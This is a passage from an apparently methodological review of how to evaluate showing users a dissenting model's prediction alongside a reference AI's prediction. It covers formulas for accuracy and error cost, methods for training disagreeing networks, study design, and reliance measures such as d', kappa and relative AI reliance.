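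The larger risk is that people who often see the model contradicted come to distrust it in general. In the example above, suppose that people are still 61% accurate alone but place 0.05 less weight on the reference model in cases without dissent. Their accuracy on those cases drops by about 1.4 points. Since those cases make up 90% of the total, overall accuracy falls by 1.3 points, more than double the direct loss of 0.5 points.

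If users learn that dissent appears on doubtful cases, they may instead follow the model more when no dissent is shown. That would improve accuracy, because the model is usually more accurate than they are on those cases. The hotel-review experiment gives no evidence about either possibility, since every review came with a dissenting prediction. An evaluation for real use would have to include cases without dissent and report accuracy on them separately.

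### When one error costs more than the other

Joint accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but a missed illness usually does more harm than an unnecessary referral. When costs differ, the quantity to compare is the expected cost per case:

expected cost = a × underreliance × (cost of rejecting a correct prediction) + (1 − a) × overreliance × (cost of accepting a wrong one)

The break-even ratio then becomes (1 − a)/a multiplied by the loss from accepting a wrong prediction and divided by the loss from rejecting a correct one.

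In a hypothetical clinic, a model has labelled 1,000 patients healthy and is wrong about 50 of them. With a single explanation, doctors reject 6% of the 950 correct labels and accept 80% of the 50 wrong ones, causing 57 unnecessary referrals and 40 missed illnesses. With dissent, they reject 14% of the correct labels and accept 50% of the wrong ones, causing 133 unnecessary referrals and 25 missed illnesses.

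Dissent reduces accuracy from 90.3% to 84.2%, so it does not preserve accuracy by any reasonable test. But if a missed illness counts ten times as much as an unnecessary referral, the weighted total of errors falls from 457 to 383. Dissent prevented 15 missed illnesses and added 76 unnecessary referrals, so it is worth having if a missed illness is more than about five times as bad as an unnecessary referral.

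The result reverses for patients whom the model labels ill. For them, wrongly accepting the prediction leads to an unnecessary referral, and wrongly rejecting it leads to a missed illness. If the model is right about 80% of these patients, the break-even ratio is 0.25 when the two errors are equally bad, but 0.025 when a missed illness is ten times as bad. The clinic might therefore want to show dissent on "healthy" labels but not on "ill" ones. An analysis that combined the two groups could miss this, because overreliance and underreliance have different consequences in each.

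*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also measures performance by expected payoff, comparing people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task. It measures two losses separately, one from following the AI too often or too rarely and the other from failing to tell the available signals apart. This is useful for evaluating dissent because it would distinguish a change in people's general readiness to follow the AI from a change in their ability to tell signals apart.

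Schoeffer and colleagues suggest using the F-score instead, which combines the share of followed predictions that were correct with the share of correct predictions that users followed. One version penalizes accepting wrong predictions more than rejecting correct ones. The F-score is harder to interpret than expected cost because its weights don't represent the cost of each error. The standard version also gives 82% to someone who follows every prediction of a 70% accurate model, even though that person's decisions are no more accurate than the model's.

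### Where the formulas fail

The accuracy identity only counts outcomes, so it holds for any set of final decisions between two labels. With more than two labels, the dissenting and reference predictions can both be wrong, so the term for overriding wrong reference predictions must be multiplied by the share of those overrides that end in the right answer. If that share stays at 60%, the break-even ratio for a model that is right 75% of the time drops from 0.33 to 0.20. Dissent could also change the share by steering people towards a particular alternative.

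Schoeffer and colleagues assume that the model is better than chance. This is reasonable for a system in use, but it can be false for the cases where two models disagree. If the second model is more accurate overall, the reference model is wrong on more than half of these cases. Following it less often on them then improves accuracy, even if users can't tell its right predictions from its wrong ones. The obvious response would be to make the second model the reference, although cost or regulation may prevent that.

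Schoeffer and colleagues also restrict their analysis to people who see the prediction together with the case. When users record their own answer before seeing the prediction, an analyst can separate agreement from reliance, and other measures become more informative. The identity still gives the accuracy of the final decisions, but the first answer can influence the second, so the rates from one procedure may not apply to the other.

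The own-judgment model depends on stronger assumptions. It assumes that when people choose to adopt the model's prediction is unrelated to whether they or the model are right on that case. It also assumes that seeing dissent doesn't change people's unaided accuracy, but a good dissenting explanation might draw attention to something they had overlooked, and a bad one might distract them. If either happens, h is no longer the accuracy of people working alone, and the calculation will misstate the effect.

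All these results are averages, and small sets of cases can depart from them by luck. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, a model gets seven of ten predictions right, and a user who follows seven of the ten at random has an 18.3% chance of being more accurate than the model. With 100 predictions from a model that is 60% accurate, someone who follows 95 at random has a 31.4% chance of beating it. A small improvement over the model is therefore weak evidence that people corrected its mistakes through good judgment.

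The formulas treat people's behaviour as fixed, so the estimated loss of 7.6 points with a stronger model assumes that people would respond to dissent as they did when the model was right on 60% of the reviews. Their response could well depend on how good the model seems, since Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which people tended to rely too much on highly skilled AI agents and too little on less skilled ones. The loss would be smaller if people kept following a visibly better model when another contradicted it.

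## Choosing the source of dissent, the cases and the comparison conditions

Whether dissent raises or lowers joint accuracy depends heavily on how often the dissenting predictions are right. Study designers largely determine this when they choose the source of dissent, before recruiting participants.

### Sources of dissent

The simplest source of dissent is a second model that happens to disagree, like the network in the hotel-review experiment. This takes little effort, but it provides dissent only on cases where the two models' predictions differ. To get more dissent, Reingold and colleagues also tried two ways of training a network to disagree and two ways of forcing a different prediction on one chosen review. They tested these methods on data, without participants.

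Training normally adjusts a network to reduce a loss, a number that grows as its predictions move away from the correct labels. The first method adds a penalty for agreeing with the reference model:

total loss = loss against the correct label + λ × loss against the opposite of the reference prediction

A larger λ gives disagreement more weight in the loss. (The paper's first formula for this penalty would punish disagreement instead, but the version used for training is right.) When the reference model is wrong about a training review, both parts of the loss favor the correct label. When the reference model is right, they favor opposite labels, and the loss is lowest when the network gives the correct label a probability of 1/(1 + λ). That is 67% at λ = 0.5 and 50% at λ = 1, where the loss no longer favors the correct label. This may be why Reingold and colleagues found training unstable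 at values of 1 or more.

The second method still trains only on the correct labels, but multiplies the loss by 1 + λ on reviews that the reference model gets wrong. At λ = 50, a mistake on one of these reviews counts 51 times as much as the same mistake on another review. Because such reviews are rare, Reingold and colleagues trained on batches of 100 reviews instead of 10, so that a batch would contain at least one.

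The table gives their results on the 320 test reviews, 38 of which the reference model got wrong. The last column follows from the two before it.

| Method | λ | Accuracy of new network | Reviews disputed | Reference errors corrected | Dissents that are correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agreement penalty | 0 | 88.9% | 8.7% | 40.1% | 55% |
| | 0.1 | 88.3% | 8.8% | 38.9% | 53% |
| | 0.25 | 85.9% | 10.9% | 34.2% | 37% |
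| | 0.5 | 80.7% | 16.6% | 35.7% | 26% |
| Extra weight on errors | 0 | 85.9% | 8.7% | 28.4% | 39% |
| | 1 | 86.5% | 8.6% | 30.5% | 42% |
| | 10 | 85.4% | 10.8% | 35.3% | 39% |
| | 50 | 82.6% | 14.9% | 40.1% | 32% |

Without a penalty, the network dissented on about 28 reviews and was right on 15 of them. With the strongest penalty, it dissented on about 53 and was right on 14, so the penalty added about 25 dissents but no correct ones. Weighting the errors more heavily worked somewhat better, adding about 20 dissents, of which 4 were correct. Accuracy fell by eight points under the strongest penalty and by three under the heaviest weighting, despite the stated aim in the paper's introduction of producing disagreement "without sacrificing model accuracy".

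If dissent makes people follow the reference model less often whether it is right or wrong, accuracy improves only when more than half of the dissents are correct. Only the first two rows meet that condition. The two rows with λ = 0 both describe ordinary training and differ only in batch size, but that difference moved the share of correct dissents from 55% to 39%. Designers should therefore measure the share on held-out cases instead of guessing it from the method.

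Reingold and colleagues repeated the exercise on census data about income, where the networks were about 75% accurate. Dissenting predictions were right about 55% of the time without a penalty and about 40% with the strongest penalty. These figures assume that the reference model was also about 75% accurate. The paper gives its accuracy as 88%, but a model that accurate would disagree with a 75% accurate network on at least 13% of cases, and the reported disagreement is 6%. A less accurate reference model makes more mistakes for a dissenting model to correct.

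### Dissent on demand

Models trained to disagree still agree on most cases. To produce dissent on any chosen review, Reingold and colleagues added that review to the training data with the opposite label and retrained the linear model. They also shrank the training set so that the added review would have more influence.

| Training reviews | Prediction flipped | Overlap in top words | Accuracy of new model |
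|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,280 | 54.3% | 0.76 | 88.0% |
| 640 | 72.3% | 0.46 | 88.9% |
| 320 | 91.0% | 0.35 | 84.4% |
| 160 | 98.7% | 0.28 | 78.0% |
| 80 | 100% | 0.23 | 67.5% |

The overlap is the number of words in both models' top lists divided by the number in at least one of them. The other method was to train an already trained network further on the single review, with the opposite label, until its prediction changed.

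| Training steps needed | Share of reviews | Overlap in top words | Accuracy of new network |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fewer than 5 | 19.7% | 0.95 | 90.2% |
| 5–10 | 20.9% | 0.88 | 89.2% |
| 10–15 | 18.1% | 0.79 | 88.6% |
| 15–20 | 19.1% | 0.77 | 88.3% |
| More than 20 | 22.2% | 0.78 | 86.9% |

These networks stayed about 88% accurate on the test set, but that figure overstates how reliable their dissent would be if a designer forced it on every review. Against a model that is 88% accurate, only 12% of those dissents would be correct.

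A network that flipped in fewer than five steps gave weight to nearly the same words as before, so its explanation would contain much the same evidence as the original network's two-sided explanation, but presented as another model's view. In the hotel-review experiment, a separately trained model reduced overreliance more than a two-sided explanation did. If easily flipped networks had the same effect on people, that effect would probably come mostly from the label "another model".

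The original prediction may also be more doubtful on reviews where it flips easily. Reingold and colleagues don't report whether it was wrong more often on those reviews, but a designer could check this on labelled cases and show dissent only where the prediction flips easily. That might raise the share of correct dissents well above 12%.

The last source is a system, usually a language model, told to argue the other side. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes counter-explanations, which give reasons why a prediction might be wrong, and compares always showing them with showing them only when the user's trust is high. The paper hypothesizes that accuracy will rise if overreliance falls "without an equal increase" in underreliance. That follows if both errors are counted as shares of all decisions. But if overreliance is a rate among wrong predictions and underreliance a rate among correct ones,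 the condition is too lenient for any model that is right more than half the time. Correct predictions then outnumber wrong ones, so accuracy can fall even when underreliance rises by less than overreliance falls.

Assigning an argument against every prediction has the same 12% problem as a forced flip, and fluent writing can make it worse. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones. Arguments against a prediction could well draw people away from correct predictions as easily as from wrong ones. The evaluator should at least give both sides the same instructions and length limit, so that a difference in eloquence is not mistaken for an effect of dissent.

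### Sampling the cases

An evaluator can sample cases as they occur in use or choose equal numbers of cases with correct and wrong reference predictions. If the model is 88% accurate, 20 cases drawn at random contain two or three wrong predictions, too few to measure one person's overreliance precisely. Balancing the cases solves this but changes the apparent effect on accuracy.

Suppose that people shown one explanation follow 75% of the model's correct predictions and 60% of its wrong ones, and that people shown dissent follow 68% and 48%. If half the predictions in a study are correct, dissent would raise decision accuracy by 2.5 points, from 57.5% to 60%. If the model is right 87% of the time in use, the same follow rates mean that dissent would lower accuracy by about 4.5 points, from 70.5% to 65.9%.

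Reweighting corrects the arithmetic. The evaluator measures accuracy separately in each group of cases and then computes:

accuracy in use = sum over groups of (group's share of cases in use × accuracy measured in that group)

When dissent appears on only some cases, the calculation needs four groups, because the reference model can be right or wrong on both disputed and undisputed cases. Each group's share must come from a random sample of real cases. If the evaluator has also picked unusually hard cases, the groups must be further split by difficulty. In *Who Goes First?*, for example, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) chose X-rays on which radiologists disagreed most, to make an effect of the AI easier to detect. Their accuracy figures therefore describe hard images rather than routine work. Only 7% of the findings they asked about were present, so someone who marked every finding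 absent would have scored 93%.

Reweighting can't correct for a change in behaviour, though. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), as the cases people were looking for became more common, people missed fewer of them and raised more false alarms. In one of the studies, the average person missed more than half of the target cases when these made up 10% of the set. The frequency of wrong predictions may affect people similarly. People who see a wrong prediction in one of every two cases may become more suspicious than people who see one in every eight, and then reweighting the follow rates from a balanced set would give the wrong estimate.

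One compromise is to raise the share of wrong predictions somewhat but keep it below half. Evaluators can learn more by giving one group of participants the natural mix and another the enriched mix, then comparing how often each group follows the model on cases that appear in both. If the rates match, they can reweight the results with more confidence.

Some researchers simulate the model's errors to control how many there are. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge whether university students would graduate or drop out. Real models were over 95% accurate on this data, so the researchers simulated one that was wrong on 4 of 15 students, chosen at random. That was reasonable for studying workflow but would suit an experiment on dissent poorly. Two real models disagree on particular kinds of case, perhaps the ones that also confuse people,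 and randomly placed errors don't reproduce that pattern.

### Whether users can check the answer

The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues show how strongly the results depend on the task. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In pilot studies, people working without the AI were right on 83.5% of the mazes. In the explanation condition, the display highlighted a path to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could discover the mistake.

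In the first study, with 340 participants, the highlighted path reduced overreliance on the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), where tracing a given path is far less work than finding one, but not measurably on small or medium mazes. In an exploratory analysis, people were also more accurate on the largest mazes with the path than without it. The next study replaced the path with written directions ("left, up, right"), which contain the same information but take effort to match to the maze. Overreliance was higher with written directions than with the highlighted path on medium and large mazes. In a small exploratory condition, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion.

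Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret these results to mean that people weigh effort against benefit. They check a suggestion when checking takes little effort compared with doing the task themselves and when a correct answer is worth that effort. As this predicts, overreliance in a fourth study was lower when each correct maze earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

Dissent would probably work differently on tasks where users can check the answer than on tasks where they can't. On a large maze, a second path to another exit gives the user two claims to test, and at least one of them must cross a wall. People who test them can abandon wrong suggestions and keep correct ones. On hotel reviews, two sets of highlighted words give the user nothing to test. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites research in which people's ability to verify a claim for themselves predicted reliance better than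 the presence of an explanation did. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that a result from one kind of task holds for the other. Dissent may also add little on an easily checked task, since a clear single explanation can already expose the error.

The number of possible answers also affects how often people match a wrong suggestion by chance. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose four exits partly because someone guessing would do so only 25% of the time. With two labels the rate is 50%, so much of what looks like overreliance can be coincidence.

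### The comparison conditions

A full experiment would compare eight ways of reaching a decision, six of them with participants.

| Condition | What an evaluator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Person alone | How accurate people are unaided, and how often they match the reference predictions anyway |
| Prediction only | The effect of the explanation, by comparison with one explanation |
| One explanation | The starting point for measuring what dissent adds |
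| One explanation plus a bare dissenting prediction | The effect of knowing that another model disagrees |
| Two-sided explanation from the reference model | The effect of contrary evidence without a second model |
| Full dissent | The effect of the whole display, and of the dissenting explanation by comparison with the bare prediction |
| Reference model alone | The accuracy lost or gained by having a person decide |
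| Automatic rule combining both models | Whether software could use the second model better than people do |

The last two need no participants, so there is no reason to leave them out. An automatic rule might adjust the two models' confidence scores to make them comparable, then follow the more confident model. Its designer should settle the rule on separate cases, or the comparison will overstate its accuracy. In the first row of the table of training methods, the reference model was right on 88.1% of the reviews, and a rule that always followed the network would have scored 88.9%. Choosing the right model in every disagreement would have given 92.9%. People who override only disputed predictions can't beat that figure, because they leave the mistakes that both models make uncorrected.

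Among the conditions with participants, the prediction-only condition is the easiest to drop if the existing system already shows explanations. The evaluator then can't tell whether the explanation was causing overreliance, but that may not affect the decision. Dropping the person-alone condition is riskier, because the evaluator could find that dissent preserves accuracy without knowing whether either display was better than no help.

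Evaluators need a condition that shows the dissenting prediction alone, which the hotel-review experiment lacked, to tell whether the dissenting explanation is worth building. Without a two-sided explanation condition, they can't rule out that showing more of the first model's evidence would have been enough. A team that only wants to know whether to turn on a dissent display it has already built could compare just the one-explanation and full-dissent conditions, adding an unaided group if it is unsure whether the existing display helps.

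Participants should stay in one condition throughout. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) show that randomizing each decision separately can give a biased answer, because experience with assistance on one case affects decisions on the next. In one of their models, the effect of experience grows with the share of recent decisions that were assisted. They also reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they use a system.

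Suppose people become 8 percentage points less likely to follow the reference model when they first see it contradicted, and a further 6 points less likely after long exposure to dissent. An experiment that shows dissent on a random half of the cases would produce only about half of that further change, so it would estimate a fall of 11 points instead of 14. Assigning people to two groups, one that sees dissent wherever the models disagree and one that never sees it, avoids this problem.

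Wang and Baiocchi also propose a design in which some people always have assistance, some never do, some gain it partway through and some lose it partway through. Researchers can see how people first react to dissent by watching those who gain assistance, and can learn from those who lose it whether having had assistance changed how they decide without it. This design needs more participants than one with two fixed groups to estimate the overall effect equally precisely, so it suits long workplace trials better than half-hour online studies.

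### Order, feedback and expertise

Readers may give more weight to whichever prediction they see first. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people an AI-written summary and a set of customer reviews for each of four products. The summary changed people's ratings much more when it came before the reviews than after them, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Product ratings have no correct answer, so the experiment doesn't show how order affects accuracy.

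The order in which predictions appear could change the effect of dissent. In the hotel-review experiment, the dissenting prediction always came second and was attributed to "another model", which may have made it seem like the lesser opinion. An evaluator can use the order planned for the real system and get a result for that order, or randomize the order between participants and report the results for each order separately.

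Studies must also choose whether to give participants feedback. Vasconcelos and colleagues told participants whether they were right during training but not during the main task, because they didn't want people's opinion of the AI to shift partway through. Spillner and colleagues gave no feedback. With feedback on every case, users could learn how often the dissent is right, whether 12% or 55% of the time, and adjust. Many real users learn the outcome months later or never. If the real system will tell users how often each model is right, the study should tell participants too, since a known track record could easily matter more than the highlighted words.

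Online studies of laypeople are a limited guide to how experts behave. Fogliato and colleagues studied veterinary radiologists reading X-rays of dogs, and they point out that experts may have ingrained habits and be reluctant to take advice from an AI. Specialists may also be able to check whether an explanation is correct, while laypeople can only judge how plausible it seems. But experts are harder to recruit. Of the 24 radiologists selected for the study, 19 finished, far fewer than an online study can quickly recruit.

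### Asking for a first answer

Many experiments ask people to answer before they see the model's prediction, so that researchers can see whether they change their answer afterward. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes. People who start out right and get wrong advice can keep their answer or wrongly change it, while people who start out wrong and get right advice can correct their answer or wrongly keep it. When the first answer matches the advice, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on it. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) also asks for an answer first, to measure how people respond to panels of AI advisers.

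But giving a first answer can change the final decision. Fogliato and colleagues found that radiologists who recorded a provisional diagnosis were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised what they had written. In contrast, Spillner and colleagues found that asking for a first decision increased overreliance on mistaken AI advice among their 300 participants. In their study, explanations raised reported trust only among people who had answered first. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes the earlier findings as unclear, though in one large study people did better when they answered first.

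The direction of the effect isn't predictable, so the experiment should ask for a first answer only if the real system will. Without first answers, researchers can use the person-alone group to estimate how people would have answered, on average, without help. If 45% of unaided people give the same wrong answer as the model on a certain review, agreement well above 45% in another group is a sign of reliance. This comparison can't show which individuals changed their minds.

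When people answer before seeing the AI's answer, their confidence is worth recording. An exploratory analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) covered 206 answers by 27 people who had initially disagreed with the AI. Higher confidence was associated with lower odds of adopting the AI's answer (odds ratio 0.58). Dissent might mostly affect people who were unsure, and an average over all participants would hide that.

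### A worked design for the hotel reviews

Suppose a review site's moderators already see the reference prediction with one explanation, and an evaluator is testing whether to add dissenting predictions. The evaluator starts with the ordinary network trained without a penalty, since its dissents were right 55% of the time. Only about 28 of the 320 test reviews are disputed, but splitting all 1,600 reviews into five parts and predicting each part with models trained on the other four should yield about 139 disputed reviews.

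Each participant judges 40 reviews, which should take about half an hour. The evaluator chooses more disputed reviews and more reviews that the reference model gets wrong than a random sample would contain, but ensures that the model is right on 33 of the 40.

| Group of reviews | Share of all reviews | Number per participant |
|---|---:|---:|
| Disputed, reference model right | 3.9% | 3 |
| Disputed, reference model wrong | 4.8% | 3 |
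| Undisputed, both models right | 84.2% | 30 |
| Undisputed, both models wrong | 7.1% | 4 |

There should be enough disputed reviews for 20 sets of 40 with no review used twice, so that the result doesn't depend on a few unusual reviews. Every set goes to the same number of people in each condition, so that no condition gets easier reviews.

The evaluator runs five conditions concurrently and randomly assigns each participant to one: person alone, one explanation, one explanation plus a bare dissenting prediction, two-sided explanation, or full dissent. The evaluator leaves out a prediction-only condition because the site already shows explanations. The four groups with a model see the same display on undisputed reviews and different displays only on disputed ones. The dissent appears below the reference prediction, where the site plans to put it. Everyone who sees a model learns that it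 is right about 88% of the time, and those who see dissent also learn that the second model is about as accurate.

Participants practise on ten other reviews with feedback, then judge the main set without it. They give only a final answer for each review, and each correct answer earns a small bonus to encourage care. The evaluator shuffles the reviews for each person and records the time spent on each review, because a display that preserves accuracy but takes much longer to read may not be worth using. Comparing the first 20 reviews with the last 20 gives an early indication of whether people are changing their habits.

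The evaluator then multiplies the accuracy in each of the four groups by that group's share of all reviews and adds the results. Undisputed reviews make up most of this sum. Suppose dissent made people 10 percentage points less likely to follow the reference model on disputed reviews, whether the model was right or wrong. Accuracy would rise by about one point on those reviews and by less than 0.1 points overall. If dissent also made people one point less likely to follow the model on undisputed reviews, where the model is right 92% of the time, overall accuracy would fall by almost 0.8 points.

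## Measuring joint accuracy and reliance

An evaluator who reports only joint accuracy can miss a large change in how people use a model. Suppose one group judges 200 reviews with one explanation, and a similar group judges the same reviews with dissent added. The reference model is right on 150 of them. With one explanation, users follow 120 of the correct predictions and override 15 of the 50 wrong ones. With dissent, they follow 110 of the correct predictions and override 25 of the wrong ones. Both groups make 135 correct decisions, for a joint accuracy of 67.5%, but users override 45 predictions in total with one explanation and 65 with dissent.

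### The four outcomes

Every decision has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the prediction was right and whether the user followed it.

| Outcome | Reference prediction | User | One explanation | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Correct following | Right | Follows | 120 | 110 |
| Harmful override | Right | Overrides | 30 | 40 |
| Harmful following | Wrong | Follows | 35 | 25 |
| Correct override | Wrong | Overrides | 15 | 25 |

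The 135 correct decisions are those in which users followed the model when it was right or overrode it when it was wrong. Overreliance falls from 70% (35 of 50) to 50% (25 of 50), and underreliance rises from 20% (30 of 150) to 26.7% (40 of 150). The rise in percentage points is one third of the fall, which leaves accuracy unchanged when the model is right 75% of the time.

The table also shows that dissent led to 20 more overrides, of which ten corrected an error and ten introduced one. Overrides can do more harm than good. In the used-car experiment of *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people overrode correct predictions in 20.8% of all trials and wrong ones in only 9.7%.

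An evaluator should publish all four counts for every display, so that readers can recalculate the result for a different model accuracy or a different weighting of errors. Many studies report less. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported decision accuracy, 13 reported overreliance and 8 reported underreliance. At least five therefore reported overreliance without underreliance, although some of these may have captured underreliance with another measure. This omission would be serious in a study of dissent, because a display that only makes people distrust the model will reduce overreliance.

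Overreliance and underreliance rates can mislead even when reported together. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives a common definition of appropriate reliance, which is to agree with the AI when it is right and disagree when it is wrong. With one explanation, users followed the model too little on balance. They made 30 harmful overrides and only 15 correct ones, and would have been 75% accurate if they had followed every prediction. Yet by the common definition, their main problem seems to be overreliance, at 70%, compared with 20% for underreliance. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues criticise the usual definition for this kind of contradiction.

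### Discrimination and readiness to follow

Researchers can use signal detection theory to measure users' ability to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones separately from their readiness to follow predictions. The theory describes how people tell a signal from noise under uncertainty, and Schoeffer and colleagues note that researchers have used it to study how people detect AI errors. Under the theory's assumptions, a user forms an impression of how trustworthy each prediction is and follows the prediction if that impression is above some threshold. Correct predictions seem more trustworthy on average, but some incorrect predictions seem more trustworthy than some correct ones.

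If both sets have bell-shaped distributions of the same width, the distance between their centres is d', measured in standard deviations:

d' = z(follow rate when the model is right) − z(follow rate when it is wrong)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 80% becomes 0.84. With one explanation, d' is 0.84 − 0.52 = 0.32. With dissent, the follow rates are 73.3% and 50%, and d' is 0.62. A user with a d' of zero cannot tell right predictions from wrong ones. Someone shown a right and a wrong prediction side by side would pick the right one 59% of the time with a d' of 0.32 and 67% with a d' of 0.62.

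Readiness to follow depends on the threshold, usually written c:

c = −[z(follow rate when right) + z(follow rate when wrong)] / 2

With dissent, the threshold c rises from −0.68 to −0.31, which means that users follow less readily. The improvement in discrimination alone would have raised joint accuracy from 67.5% to 71.9%, and the higher threshold alone would have lowered it to 62.0%. Together, the two changes leave accuracy unchanged.

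Users were already too reluctant to follow the model when they saw one explanation, and seeing dissent made them more reluctant. When a model is right three times out of four, a user with weak discrimination should override it only on very strong suspicion. With a d' of 0.62, users at the best possible threshold would follow 98% of the correct predictions and 93% of the wrong ones. Their accuracy would be 75.4%, less than half a point better than if they followed every prediction. Doubling users' discrimination therefore helps very little here unless they also become much more willing to follow the model.

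In the hotel-review experiment by Reingold and colleagues, the follow rates reconstructed from the reported averages give a d' of 0.33 both with one explanation and with dissent, so only the threshold changed. In the used-car experiment, the threshold moved in the opposite direction: it was lower with the most detailed display than with the plainest one (−0.56 against −0.31), while d' was only slightly higher (0.38 against 0.31).

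Estimating d' takes a lot of data. If the decisions are independent, the rise from 0.32 to 0.62 has a standard error of about 0.30, so 200 decisions per display are far too few to establish it. d' also has no finite value for a person who follows all or none of the wrong predictions, which is common when each person sees only a few. Analysts commonly add half a decision to each count to avoid this. Pooling everyone's decisions is simpler, but it tends to understate d' when people have different thresholds.

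### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement used in the hotel-review experiment, corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Users agree with the model on 155 of 200 reviews (77.5%) when shown one explanation and on 135 (67.5%) when shown dissent. The second figure equals joint accuracy only by coincidence. If users and the model each label half the reviews as real, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa falls from 0.55 with one explanation to 0.35 with dissent.

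Kappa cannot show whether this fall is good, because its formula doesn't include the correct answers. Users who follow 135 predictions would be 92.5% accurate if all 135 were correct and they overrode every wrong one, but only 42.5% accurate if they followed all 50 wrong predictions and 85 correct ones. Kappa would be 0.35 in both cases.

Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If users and the model each labelled 80% of the reviews real, chance agreement would be 68%, and the same 155 agreements would give a kappa of about 0.30 instead of 0.55. Two studies with different proportions of real and deceptive reviews can therefore report different kappas for the same follow rate.

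Kappa is still useful for detecting whether a display changes the model's influence, provided the evaluator also measures kappa for people who never saw the predictions, as Reingold and colleagues did.

### Measures that need a first answer

To separate the model's influence from mistakes that users would have made anyway, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask people to answer before and after they see the advice. Building on an earlier paper, *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022), they define two measures:

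- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice in which the user switches to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice in which the user keeps the first answer.

Suppose users in the 200-review example get 60% of their first answers right, both when the model is right and when it is wrong. The next table shows how many decisions end up correct, and includes two ways the dissent group could have reached the final counts given earlier.

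| First answer | Reference prediction | Reviews | One explanation | Dissent, first history | Dissent, second history |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Right | Right | 90 | 90 | 90 | 80 |
| Wrong | Right | 60 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | 15 | 25 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **Relative AI reliance** | | | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| **Relative self-reliance** | | | 50% | 83% | 50% |

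With one explanation, users followed 35 wrong predictions. In 20 of those cases they had already given the same wrong answer, and in the other 15 they switched from a correct one. When users disagreed with the model, they switched to its answer half the time, whether it was right or wrong, so their d' of 0.32 came entirely from their first answers and not from skill in judging the advice. In the first history with dissent, they switched in 33% of the cases where the model was right and 17% of those where it was wrong, so they judged the advice better.

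The second history is a serious problem for using these measures to study dissent. Users who first agreed with the reference model can change their minds when they see another model contradict it. Here, ten of them abandon a right answer and ten abandon a wrong one. Dissent has changed 20 decisions, but both measures are still at 50% because neither counts cases where the first answer matches the advice. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases, and they treat a correct final answer that differs from both the first answer and the advice as a matter of collaboration rather than reliance. That is reasonable with one adviser, but a dissenting prediction gives users an obvious reason to abandon an answer they shared with the reference model.

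An evaluator who collects first answers should therefore report all four rows of the table. Raees and Papangelis describe the "dominance view", a classification with a name for every combination of first answer, advice and final answer. Two of the studies they reviewed used it, while ten used relative AI reliance.

The two measures are also easy to misread when considered separately. Schemmer and colleagues tested them with 199 people on 16 hotel reviews, half of them with wrong advice. Without explanations, relative self-reliance was 71.9%, which they take as a sign that people could often recognise wrong advice. But relative AI reliance was 29.6%, so people also kept their first answer in 70.4% of the cases where it was wrong and the advice was right. They kept their first answer about as often when the advice was right as when it was wrong.

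When the display highlighted the important words, relative AI reliance rose to 38.9% (p = 0.05) and relative self-reliance fell to 69.5% (p = 0.54). Schemmer and colleagues argue that people did not simply rely on the AI more, since that would also have reduced self-reliance significantly. The lack of a significant fall is weak evidence of better judgment. A uniform increase in switching would have lowered self-reliance by about nine points instead of two, but the reported test statistics imply that this seven-point difference has a standard error of about six points.

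The measures are imprecise partly because each uses only part of the data. People were initially right on about 55% of the reviews, so each measure used roughly four reviews per person. The problem is worse with an accurate model. If the model is wrong on 4 of 40 reviews, a person with 60% accuracy will have only two or three cases that count towards relative self-reliance.

A more basic objection is that giving a first answer can influence the final one, which Schemmer and colleagues suggest could explain the low AI reliance in their experiment. Schoeffer and colleagues add that many real decisions don't include an independent human judgment before the AI is involved. Even so, 20 of the 22 studies in the review asked for a first answer. Schemmer and colleagues suggest that researchers could instead model how people answer without help and use the model to estimate first answers for the assisted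 group, though they warn that this too only approximates real behaviour.

### What an ideal user could have achieved

A common test of a human-AI combination is whether it is more accurate than either the person or the model alone. In the example, people are 60% accurate alone and the model is 75% accurate, so the combination would have to exceed 75%. Both displays fall short by 7.5 points. The 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* also showed a shortfall on average, as did the later update for generative AI.

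This test can't show whether anyone could have beaten 75% with the information available. To find out, Guo and colleagues compare real users with an ideal user who sees the case, the real user's answer and the model's answer. When the answers differ, the ideal user knows how likely each is to be right and picks the one more likely to be right.

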